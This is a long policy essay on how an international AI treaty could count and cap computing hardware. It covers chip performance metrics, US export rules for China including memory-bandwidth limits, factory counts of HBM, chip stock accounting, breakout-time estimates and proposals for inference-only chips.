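Some people who track AI hardware argue that a FLOP no longer means the same thing on every chip. GPUs and TPUs spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The South Korean company FuriosaAI built its RNGD chip around tensor contractions, which generalize matrix multiplication to arrays with more dimensions. Etched, an American startup, builds the operations of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, into the silicon of its Sohu chip. They argue that two chips with the same FLOP/s could therefore differ a lot in the work they do.

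The argument is weaker for FuriosaAI's chip than for the more specialized designs, because a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, which an inspector can count. The chip's advantage is that it does more arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, so it may run closer to its peak speed. This is another reason why peak speed is a misleading measure, but operations can still serve as the unit.

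A chip with one model fixed in its wiring is harder to convert, because it may have no general-purpose multiplier to count. Drafters could instead estimate its computing rate from its output. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a chip that produces 20,000 tokens per second from a model with 8 billion parameters does the equivalent of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is about a third of an H100's 16-bit peak, and close to what an H100 achieves in practice at 30 to 40% utilization. Because a chip with a fixed model can't train a new one, an agreement about training could reasonably leave it out, but an agreement about the total capacity to run AI would have to include it.

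Until 2006, US export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that an interagency group found that changes in computer design had made this unit outdated. The old formula rated ordinary machines built from cheap microprocessors as highly as specialized vector computers, which mattered more for national security. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. A treaty could use similar weights for different families of AI chips.

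The 2006 formula also shows how quickly such a unit can become outdated. It counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the scientific computing of the time. AI developers moved to numbers with fewer bits, and an H100's peak 64-bit speed is only about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

### Consumer graphics cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's and slightly more than an A100's. Gaming cards are very common, and no inspectorate could keep track of those in private homes.

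Most schemes leave out gaming GPUs. Epoch AI doesn't count them or chips for self-driving cars in its sales figures, and the US rule of January 2025 had exceptions for gaming GPUs. The draft treaty has a broader definition of AI chips, which can extend to hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it. It leaves the details to an annex.

A workable compromise is to ignore consumer gaming cards until someone gathers enough of them in one place. About 48 RTX 4090s would reach the draft treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Almost no household has that many, and a company that puts thousands of them in racks is not using them for gaming. Drafters could therefore exempt sales to consumers while still covering data centers full of consumer cards.

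### The A800 and the H800

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that both scored at least 4,800 on what is now called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Officials included the second condition because chips in a large training run constantly pass results to each other. The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992, which was 4% above the threshold, and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

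Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same peak speed for AI arithmetic as the A100 but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Both chips were legal to sell in China. Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to October 2022, the month of the rule, and estimates that the two chips made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until late 2023.

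The rule led to slower links in the H800, but it seems to have taken away very little of what buyers wanted. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that a server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, and a SemiAnalysis estimate of $270,000 for a similar server with H100s. These prices don't prove that the two were equally useful, because chips were scarce in 2023 and Chinese buyers had few alternatives.

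A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap. It replaced the old paragraph with two simpler ones and dropped link speed as a criterion. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license, including the A800 and the H800.

With only that threshold, Nvidia could have cut a powerful chip into several smaller ones and sold those instead. The bureau therefore added a second measure:

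**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters**

The A100 has a die of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496, well below 4,800, but it would also have half the area and therefore the same density. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would still cover half an A100. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, so designers couldn't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

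The second new paragraph covered weaker chips. It applied to those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A designer could keep a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 outside both paragraphs only by spreading its circuits over about 3,000 square millimeters, more than three times the area of an A100, which would waste a lot of expensive silicon.

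Nvidia also designed chips to fall just under the new thresholds. Its next data-center chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. The RTX 4090 was above 4,800, the threshold for chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centers, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700. None of this was legally evasion. Whoever sets a threshold should assume from the start that a company will design chips just under it if being slightly over would lose it a large market.

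### A cut-off or a continuous weight

A chip at or above the 4,800 cut-off needs a license, while one below it may be free of restrictions in any quantity. The reward for getting below the cut-off is very large, so designers aim just under it.

A continuous weight gives chipmakers much less to design around than a threshold does. If a country has an allowance of 790 million TPP and each chip uses up its own TPP, an A800 uses as much of the allowance as an A100, and a chip that is 10% slower uses 10% less. A maker gains nothing by slowing a chip down or splitting it into smaller ones, because the buyer can then have more chips but no more total TPP. This kind of limit therefore doesn't need a measure of performance density.

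Even so, the drafters would need a floor to avoid counting phones and laptops, but they can set it low. With a floor of 1,600 TPP, about a tenth of an H100, someone who wanted the capacity of 145,000 H100s without declaring any chips would need more than 1.4 million chips from just below the floor, along with the servers, cables and power to run them. A purchase of that size would be hard to miss. The drafters could also apply a density test at the floor to catch powerful chips that had been split into smaller ones to get under it.

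Under a continuous weight, designers would improve whatever the weight doesn't measure. A buyer with a fixed allowance of TPP wants chips that do the most work per unit of TPP, so they would favor chips that run closer to their peak and have faster links and memory. Chips are already changing in this way for commercial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A country whose chips had improved at that pace would have reported only the 2.6-fold increase.

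## Counting memory as well as arithmetic

TPP and H100-equivalents measure a chip's calculating speed but not its memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, so the two get the same score. But the H200 has six newer stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of five older ones. It holds 141 GB instead of 80 and can read 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Under a cap on TPP, a country that replaced its H100s with H200s would have 43% more memory bandwidth and the same total TPP.

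Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can generate an answer for a single user about 20% faster.

### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to use the model's weights, another name for its parameters. The weights take up tens of gigabytes, while a GPU has only about 100 megabytes of memory on the die itself, according to *WaferLLM* (2025). The chip therefore has to fetch the weights from the HBM again for every token. This gives an upper limit on speed, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states as:

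**tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model**

A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB. Nvidia gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,350 GB per second, so the chip can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens per second. Official figures for the H20 are harder to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a would-be buyer looking for a datasheet was referred to the sales team. Two trade publications, TweakTown in *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and Guru3D in *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, give 96 GB of memory and 4,000 GB per second. At that bandwidth the H20 can produce up to 57 tokens per second.

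The H20's slow arithmetic does not reduce its output here. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating 48 tokens per second takes about 6.7 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. The predicted 19% advantage is close to the 20% that ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports for chips that serve only a few users at once.

Peak memory bandwidth, like peak arithmetic, can overstate what a chip achieves in practice. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested single-user generation with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached 81%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the server's CPU takes to launch each small piece of work on the GPU. That delay should matter less for a 70 GB model, which gives the GPU more to do at each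 launch.

### What changes with many users

A company that serves many users can process their requests together, which engineers call batching. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user. The fetch takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, but the amount of arithmetic grows with each user. The table gives the upper limits for the same 70 GB model, counting only the weights and the arithmetic on them.

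| Users served together | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 at about 295. Above about 44 users the H100 is faster, and at 300 users it is almost seven times as fast.

*PAPI* (2025) found a similar shift in its analysis of a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100. With up to 16 users, memory bandwidth limited every part of the work. Above 32 users, arithmetic limited the layers that use the weights, but memory bandwidth limited the attention layers, which draw on the earlier text, at every batch size analyzed.

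The reason is that the chip keeps a separate record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache, and has to read it for each new token. Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but the chip must still read every user's cache separately. *SLIM* (2026) cites several studies which suggest that these cache reads become the main bottleneck in large batches. In the example above, the arithmetic for one user's token takes an H100 as long as reading 0.24 GB from memory. If each user's cache is larger than that, memory will limit the H100 however many people it serves. Batching therefore makes arithmetic the bottleneck for short conversations, but not necessarily for long documents or for agents that work through many steps.

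The caches also have to fit in memory. After loading the 70 GB model, an H100 has 10 GB left and an H20 has 26 GB. If each conversation's cache took 1 GB, the H100 could serve 10 users at once and the H20 could serve 26. An operator would usually have to spread the model over several chips to reach the batch sizes in the lower half of the table.

### Capacity, bandwidth and links

An agreement that counts memory must specify which of three quantities it covers. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model and how many conversations a chip can hold. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, is how fast the chip reads data from its memory. Chip-to-chip bandwidth, also in gigabytes per second, is how fast it exchanges results with other chips. How much each quantity matters depends on the work the chip is doing.

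Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, depends mainly on arithmetic. The chip processes thousands of tokens each time it fetches the model's weights, so memory bandwidth seldom limits its speed. Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters a lot, and Tom's Hardware reports that the slower links of the A800 and H800 limited how well they worked in large groups. Memory capacity affects how many chips a developer needs to hold the model during training.

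H20s are poor chips for pre-training, but enough of them could still do it. At equal utilization, a developer would need nearly a million H20s to match the 145,000 H100s in the example run. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* estimated in April 2025 that three Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as answering users, so it benefits from memory capacity and bandwidth, while the learning step needs arithmetic. No user is waiting for an attempt, so the developer can use large batches, which favor chips with more arithmetic. But attempts at hard problems can be very long, and their caches make memory important again. The chips that generate attempts need to exchange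 much less data with one another than chips in pre-training do, so a developer could put them in a separate building. The Institute for Progress adds that developers use the same kind of chip to generate synthetic training data. An agreement that treats chips like the H20 as harmless because they "only" do inference would miss both uses.

When a model serves users, memory bandwidth determines how fast each person gets an answer, and memory capacity determines how many people a chip can serve. Links between chips matter when the model is too big for one chip and must be split over several. The chips can read their parts of the weights at the same time, but they must exchange results for every token. *WaferLLM* warns that this communication is a hard problem in large clusters, and that adding GPUs mostly helps serve more people without making each answer faster.

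### How US export rules came to count memory

The US thresholds of October 2023 did not count memory, so the H20 could fall below them despite having more memory bandwidth than an H100. US officials have since added memory to the controls in three steps.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that this memory provides. The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimeter, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. One of the H100's five stacks, which delivers about 670 GB per second, would have to cover at least 335 square millimeters to fall outside the rule,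 or about 40% of the area of an A100's die. The bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some exports below 3.3 GB per second per square millimeter without a license, if the exporter and the sale meet further conditions.

The rule applied to memory sold separately but, as the Institute for Progress objected, not to chips that already had HBM in the package. Nvidia could therefore still sell the H20, which has 96 GB of HBM. The think tank proposed either controlling every data-center chip packaged with restricted HBM or adding memory bandwidth to the criteria for chips.

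On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The article reports that officials also restricted AMD's MI308. Nvidia at first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion but later reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

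A treaty shouldn't copy this wording, which ties its limit to a product whose official specifications are hard to find. The phrase "combination thereof" also leaves unclear how much memory bandwidth a designer must give up in exchange for faster links.

The third step set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, relaxed the policy on sales to China and Macau. Officials had applied a presumption of denial to license applications for chips like the H200. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the standard kind of computer memory, and HBM is one form of it. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, each about three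 quarters of the limit.

A treaty could borrow several features of the rule. Its definition of bandwidth includes GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, as well as HBM. This matters because TrendForce reported in 2025 that Nvidia was planning a chip for China with GDDR7 instead of the HBM it first intended. The definition also stops a designer from hiding memory behind a chip's external connections, because any bandwidth to memory that doesn't count as interconnect bandwidth counts as DRAM bandwidth. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity.

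The rule also caps a company's exports of a given chip to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. Because both amounts are for the same chip, measuring them in memory would give the same ratio. But if a country had one allowance for all its chips, the choice between TPP and memory would matter a great deal.

McGuire notes that the United States bans stand-alone exports to China of HBM3e, the memory in Nvidia's H200 chip. So a Chinese company can apply for six stacks attached to an Nvidia processor on better terms than for the same six stacks alone. That makes sense if the aim is to stop China from building its own AI chips, but not if the aim is to limit its total AI capacity.

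### Counting memory at the factory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is attractive as a unit because three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, supply nearly all of it. Each stack must be attached to a processor in a packaging plant, so inspectors could count the stacks as they leave the memory factory and again as they enter the packaging plant.

The count would also help check chip declarations. A company that declares 100,000 H100s should have used 500,000 memory stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 700,000, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 200,000. Some would be spares or would have failed during packaging, so the parties would need to agree on an allowance for waste. To hide chips from this check, a violator would need false records from both the processor and memory supply chains.

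Memory stacks differ in capacity and speed, so a count of stacks needs weighting, just as a count of chips does. An H100 stack holds 16 GB and delivers 670 GB per second, while an H200 stack holds about 24 GB and delivers 800 GB per second. It's therefore better to record gigabytes and gigabytes per second. These are easier to establish than arithmetic speed because they don't depend on the number format, although the format does affect what an owner can do with the memory. For example, storing the 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit numbers shrinks it to 35 GB and doubles an H100's limit for one user to about 96 tokens per second.

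A shortage of HBM would make such a limit easier to enforce, because a violator would have to take stacks that paying customers wanted. The supply of memory, rather than processors, would also determine how many chips companies could build. But a shortage lasts only until producers build more factories, so an agreement shouldn't depend on one.

Memory would be harder to count in China. According to the Institute for Progress, news of the coming US controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM. In April 2025, the institute judged that Chinese companies couldn't yet make this memory at scale, and that Huawei's stocks of memory and processor dies might be enough for about a million of its 910C chips. A count of factory output that began today would miss existing stockpiles and any Chinese production that inspectors couldn't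 see. The parties would have to declare their existing stocks and open every memory plant to inspectors, including those of any new producers.

### A limit on either arithmetic or memory

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster whose computing capacity *or* accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website counts only computing capacity.

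The memory test makes a large difference for chips like the H20. If the limit counted only arithmetic, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring, with a combined memory bandwidth almost eight times that of 16 H100s. The memory test reduces the number of H20s to 13. For H200s, it reduces the number from 16 to nine.

Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than operations per second, but they added it to stop developers from secretly spreading a training run across many small clusters that each stay below the limit. In the simplest version, each cluster holds a full copy of the model and the other numbers needed for training. If this data took 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, a cluster with 1,280 GB of memory could hold a model with up to 80 billion parameters. A developer could train a larger model by splitting it between clusters, but the clusters would then have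 to exchange much more data over slow links.

Because the test uses "or", a designer has to stay below both limits. The US rule of October 2022 used "and", so Nvidia could escape it by reducing only the link speed. Under the January 2026 rule, too, a chip that reaches either ceiling loses the more favorable review.

The draft counts memory capacity but not bandwidth, so a gigabyte of slow memory uses as much of the 1,280 GB allowance as a gigabyte of HBM, even though chips can produce answers much faster with HBM. Counting only capacity suits the draft's purpose of limiting distributed training, but an agreement meant to limit how many AI agents a country can run should count bandwidth too.

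### Chips that use other memory

Some chip designs don't use HBM. A wafer-scale chip is a single processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with its memory spread among its computing circuits. *WaferLLM* reports that such chips have tens of gigabytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of tens of petabytes per second, thousands of times that of an ordinary GPU. A factory count of HBM would miss a data center full of them. The January 2026 rule wouldn't count their on-chip memory either, because it isn't DRAM, although their arithmetic speed would put them far above the TPP ceiling. A smaller chip with fast on-chip memory and modest arithmetic speed could stay under both the memory and TPP ceilings. A treaty should therefore define memory bandwidth to include every kind of memory that holds a model's weights or caches, whether on or off the chip.

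Better software also reduces the memory that each token needs. *SLIM* describes methods that shrink the KV cache and others, such as speculative decoding, that do more arithmetic per memory fetch. In speculative decoding, a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one fetch of the weights can yield more than one token. A country under a fixed memory cap could use these methods to run more AI every year, using any idle arithmetic capacity on its chips.

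## Limiting the stock of chips

A limit on the stock of chips gives each party an allowance, in TPP, H100-equivalents or gigabytes of memory, and forbids it to hold more. To check compliance, the parties keep an account like a warehouse's:

**stock today = stock declared at the start + deliveries − transfers out − retirements**

Inspectors can check the last three terms as they change. The opening declaration is harder to check because it covers millions of chips that companies bought before anyone planned to count them.

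### Keeping the account

Each party begins by declaring its chips. A useful declaration would list every chip's model, serial number, owner and building, so that inspectors could compare it with the makers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the scheme this way, which leaves inspectors to search for the rest. They argue that if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to complete that search only once, because nobody can add new chips to a hidden site afterwards.

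Inspectors track new chips by following each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. Packaging is a good stage for counting chips because the leading AI chips need an advanced packaging method that no other company offers at TSMC's scale. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

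When a party sells chips to another party, its account falls and the buyer's rises by the same amount. The agreement would normally forbid sales to anyone outside it. Renting complicates this, because a company can use chips in another country without taking delivery of them. The parties therefore have to decide whether a chip counts against the country where it is located, its owner's country or its user's country. Location is the easiest for inspectors to check, but a location rule needs a separate provision for rented chips.

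Inspectors should watch old chips being destroyed before a party can write them off. Otherwise, the party could report 50,000 chips as scrapped and move them to another building.

Inspectors can check a declaration by picking serial numbers from it at random and asking to see those chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If only 0.1% are missing, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. An owner could stick a copied label on an older chip, so inspectors should also make some of the chips run a test calculation. Sampling a declaration can't detect chips that nobody declared.

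Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only two would cap it. Most of these proposals therefore count chips to monitor them rather than to limit their number.

### Why chips suit this kind of accounting, and what the count leaves out

Chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, and they come from very few suppliers. The machines that print them are even easier to track. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, write in Mint that ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines travel in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that transactions of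 $400 million are much easier to trace than transactions of $40,000.

Chips also leave records after the sale. Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that businesses have a strong reason to report chips to the tax authorities, because they lose large deductions if they don't. This is a good argument about companies that might cheat without their government's help, but it's weaker for a government that wants to hide chips, since it runs the tax office and can decide what foreign inspectors see.

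A limit on the number of chips applies whether they are used for training or inference. Inspectors therefore don't have to define a training run, find out where it began or learn what the chips were computing, and a developer can't avoid the limit by calling its training something else.

For the same reason, a chip count doesn't show whether the chips are being put to a permitted use or a forbidden one. A hundred thousand chips used to answer customers' questions are recorded the same way as a hundred thousand used to train a dangerous model. A stock limit can restrict the dangerous training only by restricting the permitted use too, unless the parties add a way to monitor how the declared chips are used.

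### How much of today's stock is traceable

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". That last figure is their own judgment, and elsewhere they give a range from hundreds of thousands to millions.

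A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covers facilities that house only 15% of the 20.2 million. Its researchers looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with inspectors and legal powers should be able to locate many more.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the unit "chips", but it is probably the H100-equivalent. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI put the world's total at 15 million H100-equivalents, and 20.2 million would fit as a later figure in the same series. Koopmanschap and Barten also use the unaccounted million as a rough bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and they measure clusters in H100-equivalents. If the unit is instead physical chips, a million of them could have the 16-bit speed of 700,000 H100s (if all were Amazon's Trainium2) or 2.5 million (if all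 were Nvidia's B300). An official setting up a register should confirm the unit with Epoch AI before using the numbers.

### Breakout time

Whether a million missing chips matter depends on what somebody could do with them before the other parties respond. Arms-control experts call the equivalent interval for nuclear weapons breakout time, meaning how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the number of its centrifuges partly to lengthen that time. For AI, breakout time is how long a violator with a given amount of hardware needs to finish a forbidden training run:

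**breakout time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)**

A million H100s running at 40% utilization perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so they would finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

| H100-equivalents available | Time to finish 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4 years |
| 100,000 | about 145 days |
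| 1 million | about 14 days |
| 4.5 million | about 3 days |

The lower rows are unrealistic for hidden hardware. The unaccounted chips probably belong to many owners in many places, and a million H100s in one cluster would need about 1.4 GW, which is very hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten think a violator might manage to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. With 100,000, the other parties would have nearly five months to notice.

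The table assumes a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the runs worth worrying about may now be larger. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, the run took at least 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips were as fast as H100s, or at least 1 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ if they were as fast as B300s. In the second case, a violator would need two or three times as long as the table shows to match it.

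The calculation also applies to declared chips. A country that openly leaves an agreement can use all its chips, and the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China could, on paper, finish the example run in 13 days. The American companies have far more. So finding all the hidden chips would not be enough to give the parties a long breakout time.

The parties could lower the ceiling instead. To guarantee a breakout time of a year for this run, they would have to keep a country's stock below about 40,000 H100-equivalents, a five-hundredth of the 20.2 million now in the world. That ceiling would shut down most of today's commercial AI. Any ceiling the AI industry could tolerate would leave a breakout time of days or weeks, so the parties would have to rely on monitoring how the declared chips are used.

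Breakout time also shrinks if the stock keeps growing. A country whose capacity doubles every six months can finish a run of fixed size in half the time after six months and a quarter of the time after a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The follower would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the halted leader if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later.

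The shorter that time, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them from month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone this to month 32. Gan offers these numbers as illustrations, not estimates, and they rest on assumptions about how much each government values the agreement. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it is a good reason to freeze the stock during a pause as well as monitor it.

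The model also bears on how high to set the ceilings. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal ceilings look fair, but if they are high enough to let the weaker party build up to the leader's level, they make the agreement harder to police. (Unequal ceilings would preserve the leader's advantage, which the weaker party has little reason to sign up to.)

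### Export rules that add up performance

No country has adopted a true stock limit, but the United States has written two export rules that add up the performance of many chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that used all of these chips for the example run would have needed about 290 days to finish it. The rule counted only chips exported to a country, so it came close to a stock limit only for countries that had few chips already and made none themselves.

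Officials never applied the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the National Law Review (2026). The department drafted another tiered rule but withdrew it in March 2026. In November 2026 the bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its license exception for small yearly shipments.

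The same November rule created a new control on data centers that rent out computing power. It requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they are destined for a data center outside the United States that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". That is just over 750 H100s. The threshold applies to the capacity rented to those companies, not the data center's total capacity, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it.

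According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau adds up the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment that the restricted companies can access, either at one data center or across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large cluster between two neighboring buildings.

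This way of adding limits training better than inference. Sites that cooperate on one training run are linked because they share a workload, so their TPP is added together. But a company running a finished model for customers could rent 750 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centers, 15,000 in total, and their TPP would not be added together. A treaty meant to limit a country's whole capacity should add up everything its companies rent, whether or not the sites are linked.

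It should also specify whether different customers' shares should be added together. The National Law Review describes the threshold as applying to access for "a company", while WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" receive. If ten Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each firm is under the threshold on the first reading, but the site is far over it on the second.

Drafters of a stock limit could copy the rule's treatment of changes in use. If the operator of a foreign data center starts renting chips to a restricted customer, the bureau treats this as a transfer that needs authorization, even though the chips haven't moved and someone else may have imported them years earlier. The rule also makes exporters responsible for finding out who the data center's customers are. According to WilmerHale, if the data center won't tell an exporter, the bureau presumes that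 the exporter knows of a violation.

The rule also creates a partial register of chips. It requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name, the TPP, the quantity and the date. They omit serial numbers, so an official could use them to total a company's purchases but not to check whether a particular chip in a data center was one of them.

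The rule may not last. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority for all of it, because the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill, which Congress never passed, to give it power over remote access. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

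Chinese developers felt the effect quickly. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), the Shanghai investor Bob Chen said that the restrictions, combined with American firms' efforts to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models' output, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Alibaba's chief executive, however, said that his company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Limiting a rival country's chips without its consent encourages it to make more of its own. Those chips don't appear in export records, but a stock limit that both sides accept could cover them.

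### Limiting only the chips that can train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen, proposed a way to keep commercial AI running under a tight stock limit. Their "hardwired pause" would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models, perhaps for ten years, but let factories make chips that can only run existing models. As these inference-only chips became available, governments would phase out older training-capable chips. They would allow some training-capable chips to remain in internationally governed "preserves", for research that scientists declare and conduct openly.

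Inference-only chips are possible because training needs operations that inference doesn't. To answer a question, a chip passes data forward through a model whose weights stay fixed. To train, it must also keep its intermediate results, work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and write the new weights. Many chips training together must also keep exchanging these changes. A designer can leave out the circuits for some of these steps or make the steps very slow. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could even block any model that hadn't passed agreed safety standards.

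The most restrictive design fixes one model's weights in the silicon, so the chip can't run anything else. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports on one such chip, Taalas's HC1, which has the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 built in and, according to Taalas, produces up to 17,000 tokens per second. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. These chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace their best models so often, but Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would remove this drawback.

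More flexible inference chips are less reassuring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. They warned that engineers could probably repurpose some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Future chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, and their designers should expect people to try hard to get around this.

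How slowly inference-only chips must train depends on how many of them a violator controls. Suppose they replaced the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the same inference speed, and one violator somehow controlled all of them. For the example run to take a year, each chip would have to train about 500 times more slowly than an H100. If the violator had a tenth of the stock, a factor of 50 would be enough. The proposal therefore needs an agreed test of how slowly a chip trains, and inspectors in the factories to confirm that the chips match the approved design.

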